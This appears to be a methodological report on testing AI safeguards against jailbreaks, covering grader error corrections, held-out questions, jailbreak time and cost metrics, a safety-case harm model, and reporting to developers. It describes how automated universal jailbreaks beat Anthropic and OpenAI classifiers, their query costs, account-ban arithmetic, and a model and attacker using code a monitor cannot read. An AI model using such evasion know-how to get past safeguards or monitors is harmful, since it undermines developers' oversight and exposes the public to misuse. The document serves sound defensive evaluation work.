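The scores can't show which company had the better classifier. Anthropic supplied the questions for its own system, while for GPT-5, AISI wrote different questions that clearly broke OpenAI's policies. The attack on Anthropic's system also had to get the answer past a classifier, whereas the OpenAI test covered only the classifier that checks the question.

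### Was the answer harmful and correct?

A model that doesn't refuse may still avoid the question. If a pupil asks the homework tutor for an essay on the Tudors, it might send back a page on how to plan an essay, in which case the school's safeguard has held. If it writes the essay but names the wrong wives for Henry VIII, the safeguard has failed, although the pupil has gained very little.

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) asked eight AI graders to sort the same 900 responses into refusals, evasive answers, compliance and gibberish. The reference grader classified 52% of the responses as something other than refusals, but only 17% as compliance. Counting every non-refusal as a success would therefore have about tripled the number of reported jailbreaks.

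Some test software does little more than search responses for refusal phrases. *PandaGuard* (2025) compared a grader of this kind with three AI graders and found that the phrase-matching grader consistently gave much higher success rates. Phrase matching is useful for sorting thousands of responses quickly, but a team shouldn't publish the resulting count as a jailbreak rate.

Evasive answers score low on a rubric like AISI's because they contain few of the required details. The rubric is less good at catching mistakes. An answer could include most of the details, plus one error that ruins the method, and still score well. An expert should therefore read some of the highest-scoring answers to look for errors, ideally without knowing which attack produced them. If the expert finds many errors, the team should report separately how often the safeguard failed and how often the attacker got something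 usable.

### Does the attack work on new questions?

AISI's software developed its attacks on a small number of questions, and the testers then scored the attacks on questions the software had not used. The institute can call the jailbreaks universal because the published scores come from those unseen questions.

The paper also reports a simpler experiment, in which AISI built a basic classifier from a small OpenAI model. The software developed an attack using a single HarmBench question, and the testers tried that attack on the whole HarmBench collection. As the attack improved on the one question, it also worked on more of the others, including questions on unrelated subjects. When expert questions are scarce, a team may therefore be able to develop an attack on very few of them and keep the rest for scoring.

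Held-out questions lose their value once red-teamers start adjusting an attack in response to results on them. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network of government institutes, recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five for exploring, 70–80% of the total for tuning methods, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

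The guide covers capability tests and explicitly excludes red-teaming, but the same reasoning applies to jailbreak tests. Its proportions may not suit them, however. Holding back 20% of 50 expert-written questions leaves ten for the final score, so each question changes the success rate by ten percentage points. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a team that needs only a few questions to develop its attack should hold back far more than 20%.

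The new questions also have to differ substantially from the ones used to develop the jailbreak. If the tutor's jailbreak was developed on "Write an essay on Henry VII", success with "Write an essay on Henry VIII" adds almost no evidence that it works more widely.

### Does it work again?

The same input can produce different answers even when testers choose the setting that should remove randomness. According to NAAIMES, one reason is that a provider may process requests in batches that affect the output.

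The team should therefore record both the overall success rate and the number of successful tries on each question. The repeated-attempt formula overestimated success in the hijacking tests, so it is not a substitute for these counts.

Against Anthropic's classifiers, taking the best of 50 tries raised the average score from 25.5% to 39.9%. Further prompting, which changed how the testers asked, raised it to 68%, a larger gain than the 49 extra tries produced. Testers who only repeated their first approach would have seriously underestimated what the jailbreak could release.

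The best-of-50 figures depend on someone being able to pick out the best answer. AISI's testers had a rubric for this, but a novice attacker wouldn't have one. A person with 50 conflicting sets of instructions and no way to tell which is right may be little better off than a person with a single set. The average score is therefore closer to what a novice could use, while the best score is closer to what an expert could use.

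### Has the model lost ability?

Some jailbreaks work by making the request strange, which can also make the answer worse. CAISI saw something similar with GLM-5.2, whose answers often became less detailed under a jailbreak.

To check whether a jailbreak lowers the model's accuracy, testers can ask it harmless questions of similar difficulty with and without the jailbreak, as UK AISI did in its May 2024 test. They need a fair number of questions to tell a real drop from chance. Suppose the model gets 80% of 200 questions right normally and 75% of another 200 right under the jailbreak. The margin of error on that difference is about eight points, so the five-point drop could be due to chance. Using the same 200 questions both times usually gives a more precise comparison, because it removes differences in difficulty between the two sets.

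A model may hold back only on dangerous subjects, which harmless questions would not reveal. If the developer provides a version without safeguards, its score on the harmful questions gives a ceiling for the jailbreak's score. A jailbreak score of 68% would be close to complete success if the unprotected model scored 70%, but much less impressive if it scored 100%. Without a ceiling, readers can't tell whether the missing marks are due to the safeguards, the jailbreak or gaps in the model's knowledge.

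### Can another team reproduce it?

The simplest way to reproduce an attack is to have a colleague run it on the same system from a clean account. This catches mistakes such as a forgotten setting or an earlier conversation that influenced the answer. A better test is to give another team the method and have them develop their own attack.

According to the paper, Anthropic and OpenAI each replicated AISI's attack, working with the institute. Anthropic also verified that the attack would have met its reward programme's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that it was the first fully automated attack the company knew of to beat its classifiers using only what an outsider can see of the system. OpenAI verified that it was the first automated attack the company knew of to succeed against GPT-5's input classifier without starting from attacks made by people.

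These confirmations are credible because both companies admitted that their own defences had failed. They show that the method works and was new to both companies. They are weaker evidence for the exact scores, which depend on the questions, the rubric and the follow-up prompts as well as the attack.

UK AISI says that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. Outsiders would need longer, because AISI withheld the attack strings, the code and some details. AISI watched experienced engineers try to build the software from the public paper alone, and concluded that they would need to do substantial further research.

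An ordinary attacker would also face account bans, from which AISI was exempt. The software sent about 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system and 800,000 to OpenAI's, and the classifiers flagged many of them. If the classifiers flagged only one query in ten, and the developer closed an account after 50 flags, an attacker sending 660,000 queries would lose 1,320 accounts.

An attacker who already has the software and can't be banned would pay about $330 for the queries to Anthropic's system and $210 for those to OpenAI's. AISI took months to develop the software. The attack therefore shows that a capable team can defeat Anthropic's classifiers, but not that the less skilled attackers the classifiers were designed to resist could do so.

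### Does it survive an update?

A jailbreak result applies to a particular system at a particular time. AISI tested Anthropic's classifiers as they stood on 27 November 2025 and OpenAI's as they stood on 6 and 7 November. By February both companies had developed defences specifically against this attack, so the scores may already have been out of date when they were published.

The model's name isn't enough to identify what the team tested. The paper gives a dated version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only the name "gpt-5" for OpenAI's model. NAAIMES recommends recording the version, the provider and all relevant settings, because the same model can have materially different abilities on different providers. A jailbreak test should also record the exact dates of testing, because a developer can change a classifier without renaming the model it protects.

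If the old attack fails after an update, the developer may have blocked only that string of text, so the team should develop a new attack with the same method. AISI argues that its software is a general method rather than a single flaw a company can patch, and that better classifiers alone may not stop it. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. A retest on exempt accounts would have to count what this monitoring detected, or it would miss the main defence AISI proposed.

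### Correcting for grader error

All of these checks depend on a grader, and graders make mistakes. Suppose a grader catches 90% of true successes and wrongly passes 5% of failures. If the true success rate is *p*, the grader will on average report:

reported rate = 0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

Solving this for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (reported rate − 0.05) / 0.85

A reported rate of 12% therefore implies a true rate of about 8.2%. The table shows the effect at other levels.

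| True success rate | Rate the grader reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 8.2% | 12% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 81.5% |

The error matters most when jailbreaks are rare. If 1,000 attempts include ten true successes, the grader catches nine of them but also counts about 50 failures as successes, so more than four in five of the reported jailbreaks are mistakes. If a developer cut its true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the reported rate would fall only from 5.9% to 5.1%. When the true rate is above one third, the same grader reports too few jailbreaks and makes the safeguards look better than they are.

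Taking the best of many attempts makes a false pass much more likely. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of 50 failed attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A "best of 50" success rate from this grader would be nearly meaningless unless a person had read the successes.

The correction also needs good estimates of the two error rates. Suppose the team had people check 100 failed attempts and found that the grader had wrongly passed five. The true rate of false passes could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, and a reported success rate of 12% could mean a true rate from about 1% to 12%. If there are few reported successes, it is better to have an expert read all of them. This removes most of the false passes, and the team can spend the rest of its effort checking a sample of the failures for missed successes.

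A grader's error rates also vary with the kind of answer. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, from July 2025, lists known biases of AI graders, which may favour long answers, a particular style, certain keywords or answers from models in their own family. A correction that a team worked out using short answers may therefore be wrong for long ones.

To deal with this, *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the grader's biases and the tested model's performance together. Its statistical model treats each score as a sum of separate effects, such as which model answered, how long the answer was, and whether a person or an AI graded it. If people and an AI grade some of the same answers, the analysis can show that the AI is, say, two points more generous overall and five points more generous to long answers. It also gives a range for each estimate. The method still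 needs human grading, because without it testers couldn't tell which way the AI grader leans. UK AISI has published the software for other testers to use.

### How unreliable AI graders can be

Research since 2025 suggests that an error rate of 5% or 10% would be good for a grader. In Bin Safi's study, eight graders scored the same responses, and their estimates of compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two recently released graders differed by about 30% on how often the same jailbreak tests had succeeded against two of its models. With gaps that large, switching graders could easily be mistaken for a large improvement in safety.

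Graders both overcount and undercount successful jailbreaks. In Bin Safi's study, three small models that anyone can run locally missed most of the successes. They tended to label a harmful answer as evasive if it was presented as a story or a historical account, a format that several common jailbreaks use to get answers. One of the models found no compliance in a second set of 900 responses, yet it agreed with the reference grader on 78% of them because most were obvious refusals. People who read a sample of each set found more compliance than the reference grader had, though the samples were small.

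*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) mostly found the opposite error, with graders marking harmless answers as harmful. People labelled 6,642 answers that one AI grader had marked as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other graders did little better than guessing. In one comparison, an attack that generated thousands of responses and kept the most promising looked like the strongest, but it became the weakest after the researchers corrected for these errors.

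The coin-flip result doesn't mean that graders guess on every answer, because the study left out everything the first grader had judged safe, including plain refusals, which are the easiest to classify. This also meant the study couldn't show how many successes that grader had missed. It used specialist graders and open-weight models that were already dated when the paper came out. It also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to help, even if the instructions would have failed, so the number of useful answers was presumably even lower.

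A second AI grader is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In the same study, graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, probably because they shared the same weaknesses. Agreement can also be high because one label is very common. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), from Canada's National Research Council and the Singaporean agency IMDA, compared graders' verdicts on the same answers in six languages. One grader was consistent 99.9% of the time on whether the model had refused to give advice in areas such as finance, but its score after correction for chance was zero. Almost none of the answers were refusals, so the grader could have been just as consistent by always giving the same verdict.

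The wording of an answer can change a grader's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that after changes such as a different style, a grader missed up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful answers. When text was designed to fool the grader, some graders passed every harmful answer as safe. A jailbreak that makes a model answer in verse or code may therefore fool both the safeguard and the grader, and the team will record a successful jailbreak as a failure.

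Human graders disagree too. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of people gave the same label to 85% of the answers they both graded in one set and 79% in the other. RAND, an American research organisation, reported average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points for AI graders that scored long answers against rubrics, but the best AI grader did as well as a small group of non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost. An AI grader can therefore reasonably replace untrained readers, but an expert should still make the final decision on a dangerous answer.

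Bin Safi's easiest remedy is to publish how many answers the grader put in each category. A reader who sees hundreds of evasive answers and no compliance will know to ask to see some of the evasive ones. Beside the counts, the report should give the grader's name and version and the exact wording of its instructions. A single decision about how to label answers that explained how to prevent a crime, rather than how to commit it, changed the share of non-refusals by almost nine points.

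### When no attempt succeeds

Zero successes in *n* tries doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The largest success rate *p* that would still produce *n* failures in a row 5% of the time is approximately:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a jailbreak fails in all of n attempts, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is approximately 3/n. After 50 failures the true rate could still be as high as 6%, and after 300 it could be 1%. To claim a rate below one in a thousand, a team needs about 3,000 failures in a row.

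The tries have to be independent. Thirty questions tried ten times each don't count as 300 independent tries, because a question that fails once is likely to fail again. To be cautious when generalizing to new questions, the team can set *n* at 30, which gives an upper bound of 10%. The bound applies only to the attack the team tried.

The bound also assumes a perfect grader. If the grader catches 90% of successes, the bound rises only slightly, to 3/(0.9*n*). But the small model that graded all 900 responses as non-compliant would have given an upper bound of 0.33%, while four of the other graders put the rate between 14% and 20%. Before relying on a result of zero successes, the team should give the grader some answers that experts know to be harmful and check that it catches them.

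Hundreds of repeated tries are expensive, particularly with agents, so UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that determines when to stop testing. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) describes how optstop tracks the range in which the true score probably lies and stops testing a question, or a whole group of questions, when that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Harder cases continue up to the planned limit. In trials on public benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and writing, optstop cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimated scores.

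Jailbreak tests are a harder case because one rare success may be the most important result. An attack that succeeds on average once in 200 tries has about a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and the estimated success rate would then look stable at zero. The tool requires more data when the estimated rate falls below 1%, which reduces this risk. But the reported savings come from ordinary benchmarks, not from attacks on well-defended models. AISI suggests trying the tool first on finished evaluations, or running it alongside a full test without letting it stop the test. A red team should do one of these before letting the tool end a search for rare failures.

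### Joint tests by the institutes

The International Network's three joint exercises give some idea of how closely institutes' results agree. In the first, in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore initially scored 89.9% on school mathematics problems, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the United States. The teams compared their code and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how the software extracted the final result. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

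On a reading test, the American team deliberately spent more time improving its prompts and got a score of 82.7%, compared with 73.3% for the British team. Neither test involved jailbreaks, but both problems could affect a jailbreak test. A length limit might cut off a harmful answer just before the crucial step, and one team's follow-up prompts might get far more out of the same jailbreak than another's. These teams met every week and marked questions with known answers, so the results of separate teams with their own attacks and rubrics could easily differ by much more.

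The second exercise, in early 2025, did include jailbreaks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, with 251 of the prompts covering jailbreaking and similar attacks. The models' safeguards were weaker against these attacks than against any of the other four kinds of harm. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and native speakers at the other institutes checked the AI grader's verdicts. Only Australia and Japan also ran tests independently, in one language each, so the exercise provides more evidence about grading than about whether institutes can reproduce each other's results.

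The native speakers found answers that would be hard for any grader to judge. In Cantonese, Malay, Swahili and some other languages, a model might begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions. Some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The institutes concluded that an AI grader was promising as a first pass but still needed human oversight. They also acknowledged that most of the results came from a single run, with few people checking each language.

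AI graders did worse when the institutes tested agents. In the third exercise, published in July 2025, two AI graders disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on whether an agent had behaved safely, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In most languages the AI graders were more lenient than people because they missed subtle problems and inconsistencies. The correction formula needs separate figures for missed successes and false passes, so institutes should publish both.

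A separate part of that exercise tested agents' hacking skills, and the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. A red team that attacks an agent could similarly credit the safeguards when a broken tool stopped the harmful action, so someone should read the records of failed attempts as well as successful ones.

The Network turned some of these lessons into the NAAIMES guide, which it completed in July 2026. The guide tells evaluators to validate AI graders against human judgements, run several trials and report the uncertainty in their results. It leaves safeguard testing for possible future work, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the next guidance will focus particularly on agents' capabilities. In the three exercises, no two institutes developed their own attacks on the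 same safeguards and compared the results. Until institutes do this, nobody can tell how much of the difference between a British and an American jailbreak score comes from the model and how much from the team.

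## Turning test results into a measure of safeguard strength

A red team that has found and checked a jailbreak can report that the safeguards failed. A developer deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how hard those safeguards were to beat. Suppose a pupil can get either of two AI homework tutors to write an essay, the first by rewording the request for a minute and the second by rewording it every evening for a week. Both tutors' safeguards failed, but few pupils would spend a week getting past the second.

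Testers have tried to express this difference in several ways, and each depends on assumptions that are easy to miss.

| Measure | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Over seven hours for one model | Testers have similar skill, tools and luck each time |
| Money spent | $58 for Grok 4.5 | The attacker has the testers' software and follows their procedure |
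| Success rate under a fixed budget | 63 of 1,000 attacks | The attacks resemble those a real attacker would try |
| Estimated effect on misuse | Expected harm per year with and without the model | Experts can estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how often they will succeed |

### UK AISI's hours

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. Its best-known safeguard result compares two of these models released six months apart. In tests on biological misuse, an expert red-teamer needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one.

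The sample is therefore two unnamed models, with one discovery time for each. AISI generally ran its automated tests ten times per task, but a person can discover a given jailbreak only once.

AISI also used two definitions of success. For this pair, the attack had to make the model comply with a high proportion of harmful requests it had been trained to refuse. AISI cautions that compliance doesn't show whether the information was accurate or usable by a novice. For its other timing comparisons, the jailbreak had to extract information almost as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. That is a harder target, so the two sets of times shouldn't be mixed.

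The red-teamer spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a published attack, and the seven hours developing a new one. Whoever devised the published attack may have worked on it for days, but AISI didn't count that time. If someone published the seven-hour attack, the next person could probably repeat it in minutes until the developer fixed it. The time therefore depends on what is publicly known on the day of the test as well as on the safeguards. This is realistic, since attackers can read the same websites, but a model's time can drop sharply within a day.

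The UK government presented the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. AISI describes the models only as two leading systems, so they may not be successive versions of one product. The figure also measures the increase in the time an expert needed, which doesn't mean that risk fell by the same factor.

Times vary just as much within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies often build extra monitors for one category of request and rely on the model's own refusals for the rest. AISI adds that categories with few innocent uses may be easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests without annoying customers. Even within a category, some models answered certain malicious requests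 without a jailbreak. A bank worried about fraud would therefore learn very little from a model's five-hour result for biological misuse.

### Does a more capable model resist better?

AISI also compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from its 2025 public contest with Gray Swan. The relationship was weak, with GPQA scores accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the recent progress to companies' investment in defences. AISI suggests that a more capable model could be easier to attack if its monitor doesn't keep up, for example when the attacker and the model communicate in a code that the monitor can't read.

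The Trends Report doesn't give the number of models behind the 0.097 figure. If the figure covers all 22 models in the contest, a standard calculation gives a range of about −0.13 to 0.65 for the true correlation. At the upper end, capability would account for about 40% of the variation. The results are therefore good evidence against relying on capability for protection, but there are too few data to show that capability makes almost no difference. The data also come from attacks on agents in a contest, so they may not apply to a chatbot that refuses questions about weapons.

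### From hours to strength

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and luck is one reason. Suppose that an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in each hour of work. If two models are equally strong, the chance that a particular one takes at least *r* times as long as the other is:

1/(1 + *r*)

For the gap between 10 minutes and seven hours, *r* is 42 and the chance is about 2%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Luck could more easily explain the gap between 30 minutes and five hours for different providers' latest models, since two equally strong models would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about 18% of the time. A gap between six hours and seven is not evidence that one model is stronger, because equally strong models would differ by at least that much more than 90% of the time.

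Real searches won't follow this rule exactly, since experts learn as they go. AISI also chose which comparisons to publish, and luck is more likely to have contributed to the most striking difference between two of 30 systems than to the difference between a random pair.

Jailbreak times can hold steady even when safeguards improve, because testers improve too. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. If a team becomes twice as fast in a year, a model that takes it six hours to jailbreak today would have taken it 12 hours a year ago.

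Reusing tools from earlier tests has a similar effect. UK AISI's automated attack took months to develop but costs only a few hundred dollars to run. If the team counts only the time spent on each new model, the earlier work makes that model look weak. Counting all the development time makes the first model attacked look very strong and the next one much weaker.

An institute could separate these effects by keeping an old model and its safeguards unchanged and having testers who have never seen it attack it every year. If their time fell from seven hours to two, readers would know that the testers had become faster. The developer would have to cooperate, because an outside team can't preserve a closed model's classifiers. Without such a check, a published time should at least come with a list of the tools the testers started with.

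### Newer models

UK AISI has since tested stronger models on different tasks from the biology questions used for the early figures. The table lists the results together, but they don't form a single scale.

| System | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier unnamed model | 10 minutes | Public attack worked for biological misuse |
| Later unnamed model | Over 7 hours | New universal jailbreak for biological misuse |
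| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | About 6 hours | Jailbreak developed |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A few hours | Jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | About 2 days | Jailbreak extended to malicious tasks with several tool calls, but not to complete long tasks |
| GPT-5.6, before launch | Hours, in some cases | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing |

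Fable 5 is the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the hacking safeguards use a small detector that reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most of Anthropic's services, an older and less capable model, Opus 4.8, handles the blocked request. A tester who gets an answer therefore has to check which model wrote it, because help from Opus 4.8 doesn't show that the tester got past Fable 5's safeguards.

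Anthropic concluded that breaking these safeguards was "extremely difficult", though not impossible. UK AISI's figure of a few hours applies only to single questions, so it may not contradict that description. Anthropic trained its classifiers mainly on long agent tasks, which it considers the route to widespread abuse, and UK AISI did not get Fable 5 to complete one. The classifiers also flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a set of hacking tasks, but nobody was trying to evade them in those attempts. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so a shorter attack might finish before being flagged.

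The institute warned against ranking Fable 5 by these times. According to SC Media, it called the results interim and said that the testing window had been compressed and that it had to adapt its methods substantially to long agent tasks. Some of the two days was therefore spent learning how to run the test, so the time may overstate how long a practised team would need for tool calls. Because the window was short, the test also doesn't show whether a few more days would have produced a complete attack.

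Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which summarises OpenAI's system card, reports that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks supported long hacking tasks and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. It also reports that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks before release. Penligent is a secondary source, but OpenAI itself describes the same cycle of reproducing attacks, mitigating them and retesting.

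OpenAI also reports that its automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip. That is a large effort, but to judge the strength of the safeguards, a reader would also need to know how many jailbreaks the searches found and whether new ones became rarer towards the end.

Changes in what developers block make the series even harder to extend. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, allows some searching for software flaws that Fable 5 blocked. A team that reused its Fable 5 questions could record an instant successful jailbreak when the new model answers a request it is supposed to answer.

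### FAR.AI's prices

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 avoids the problem of improving testers by applying the same set of attacks to every model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, explain how they estimate what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak. In outline:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

Their imagined attacker tries each attack on eight harmful requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. The attacker then tests the survivors on about 100 requests and stops at the first that works on three quarters of them. The estimate also discounts near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick amount to a single weakness. It gives these prices for the two models that failed:

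| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Hacking | $206 | $581 |

The better-known figures of $58 and $278 come from a simpler calculation, dividing the money spent attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also gives $24 for hacking on Grok, apparently another average of this kind. The announcement says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report doesn't support this. The report counted jailbreaks that worked in at least one domain, and found none on Grok 4.5 that met the standard for biology.

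The prices also depend on the attacker's method. An attacker who skipped the quick check on eight requests would pay roughly five to eleven times as much on these two models. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. They also warn that the amounts are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

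Success rates under a fixed budget give a different impression of the gap between Grok and Gemini. FAR.AI's random attacks succeeded three and a half times as often on Grok as on Gemini (6.3% versus 1.8%), but its expert-guided attacks succeeded less than twice as often (77% versus 46%).

Some of the apparent strength in biology may come from FAR.AI's automated grader, which missed 33% of the successful biology jailbreaks that people had identified in a sample. If it missed the same share for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the grader also missed 27% of successes on explosives and FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks there. UK AISI's times also independently support the idea that companies defend biology best.

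### Why passing a fixed set is a minimum

UK AISI had already found jailbreaks for models on which FAR.AI found none. Its testers had broken Fable 5's safeguards for single hacking questions the month before. They had also jailbroken GPT-5.5 and, according to Penligent, GPT-5.6.

Both results can be true. OpenAI had worked on fixes before it released GPT-5.6, so UK AISI's attacks might not have worked in July. FAR.AI tested only chat, using attacks that consisted of a single message and at most a few scripted follow-ups, while UK AISI's team also attacked agents.

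The most important difference is that UK AISI's attacks were adaptive and FAR.AI's were static. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, including UK AISI's automated one, because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore least informative about the models that scored best.

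The $14,200 figure doesn't distinguish between the strongest models either. It is the same for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and biology on Grok because the rule for zero successes bases it on how much FAR.AI searched. If breaking Fable 5 would really cost $20,000 and breaking GPT-5.6 Sol $2 million, the leaderboard would still show them as equal.

A failure is much more informative than a pass, because anyone who can assemble public techniques could probably repeat the attack, and other companies already use defences that stop it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes making the standard a requirement for public purchasing, which is sensible for ruling models out. But a government that treated a pass as approval would be relying on attackers not to adapt.

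### From red-team effort to expected misuse

A developer can't tell from any of these measures how many hours or dollars are enough. In a May 2025 safety case, Clymer and colleagues try to answer this by converting red-team effort into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, the developer has to show that its safeguarded model adds less than a set amount of expected large-scale harm per year.

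To measure the effort needed to evade its safeguards, the developer has red-teamers work through a set of harmful requests written by experts. For each person, it plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards, adding time penalties for account bans. The developer also retrains its safeguards on the jailbreaks it discovers, as it would after release. It does this every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first, because a red-teamer with a working jailbreak could otherwise rush through the whole set before the fix arrived.

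**Estimate the danger without safeguards.** Experts judge how many people attempt the harm each year (*a*), how much damage a success would do (*D*) and how long people persist before giving up. They also estimate how the chance of success rises with time, both for someone with no AI and for someone using the model without safeguards. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how attempts are distributed by length, the expected harm per year is:

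risk = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

**Add the delay.** Suppose an attacker makes *Q* useful requests a day, and that fulfilling *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) extra days of evading safeguards. The attacker then makes the same progress as before, only later:

*p*(safeguards, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(no safeguards, *r*/*Q*)

The developer recalculates the risk with this slower curve, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model to find the harm the model adds.

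An invented example shows how the delay reduces harm. Suppose a project takes 30 days (60 requests at two a day) and safeguards add another 60 days. Twenty people attempt it each year. Half of them would persist for 30 days but only a tenth for 90, and one in ten of those who finish succeeds. Without safeguards, the model's users would have one success a year on average (20 × 0.5 × 0.1). With safeguards, they would have 0.2 (20 × 0.1 × 0.1). If there would have been 0.1 successes a year without any AI, the safeguarded model adds 0.1.

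The developer **compares the estimated added harm with the threshold** and releases the model only if the estimate is below it. After release, the developer keeps the red team working and updates the estimate. If the risk is forecast to cross the threshold, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before that happens.

The developer finds out how quickly it must act by simulating the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the risk crosses the limit three months later, because attackers still need time to finish their projects. The one-month deadline for fixing a dangerous weakness is therefore short enough.

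Once someone has a lasting universal jailbreak, fulfilling 60 requests takes hardly more work to evade the safeguards than fulfilling one. By this method, seven hours of expert work would add about a day to the 30-day project in the example, and almost nobody would give up because of that. UK AISI's times are therefore reassuring only if novices would need far longer than experts, as AISI expects, and can't obtain an expert's jailbreak. Otherwise, most of the protection has to come from bans and quick fixes, and the time to a first jailbreak doesn't measure their effect.

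### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model and admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can err on the side of caution with each. The hardest to defend is the assumption that attempts are independent and their number stays fixed. A jailbreak posted online helps every attacker at once, and news of it may encourage people who would never have tried. The worst-case simulation also assumes that the release of a jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when. If a public jailbreak doubled the number of attempts, the risk could cross the limit well before the three months ended.

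Another doubtful assumption is that the model affects risk only by saving time. The model might also suggest a more damaging plan or give someone the confidence to start, and neither effect would appear in the red team's curves.

The argument also assumes that red-teamers are more skilled, on average, than individual novices. But the person who matters is whoever first finds a jailbreak and shares it. Suppose a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours of searching on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. If 1,000 hobbyists are looking, one will find it after each has searched for about an hour, on average. Clymer and colleagues try to address this by letting the red team search websites and black markets for jailbreaks for as long as the model is on sale. That would catch a jailbreak that someone posts or sells openly, but not one that circulates in a private group.

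The expert estimates may be the largest source of error, because attempts at large-scale harm are rare and there is little data on how many people try or how long they persist. Clymer and colleagues describe their version as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that a developer who makes every estimate cautious may cause false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

A developer can use the model to compare two safeguard designs even if experts disagree about how many attackers there are. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply the risk both with and without safeguards, so they cancel out when the developer compares the two. In the example, safeguards cut the expected number of successes to a fifth whether 20 people try each year or 2,000. The disagreement does matter when the developer decides whether to release, because the limit is an absolute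 amount of harm. With 2,000 attempts a year instead of 20, the same safeguards would leave 20 expected successes instead of 0.2.

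## Reporting to developers and deciding what to publish

Only the developer of a closed model can stop other people from using a jailbreak against it, so a government team normally reports its findings to the company in private. It then has to decide how much to tell other developers, customers and the public.

### From private report to retest

The private report has to let the developer's engineers reproduce the attack. They need the exact inputs, the model version, the settings, the date and a list of the safeguards that were running. If they can't reproduce it, the testers may have been lucky, or the company may have switched off a safeguard for the testers that it keeps on for ordinary customers.

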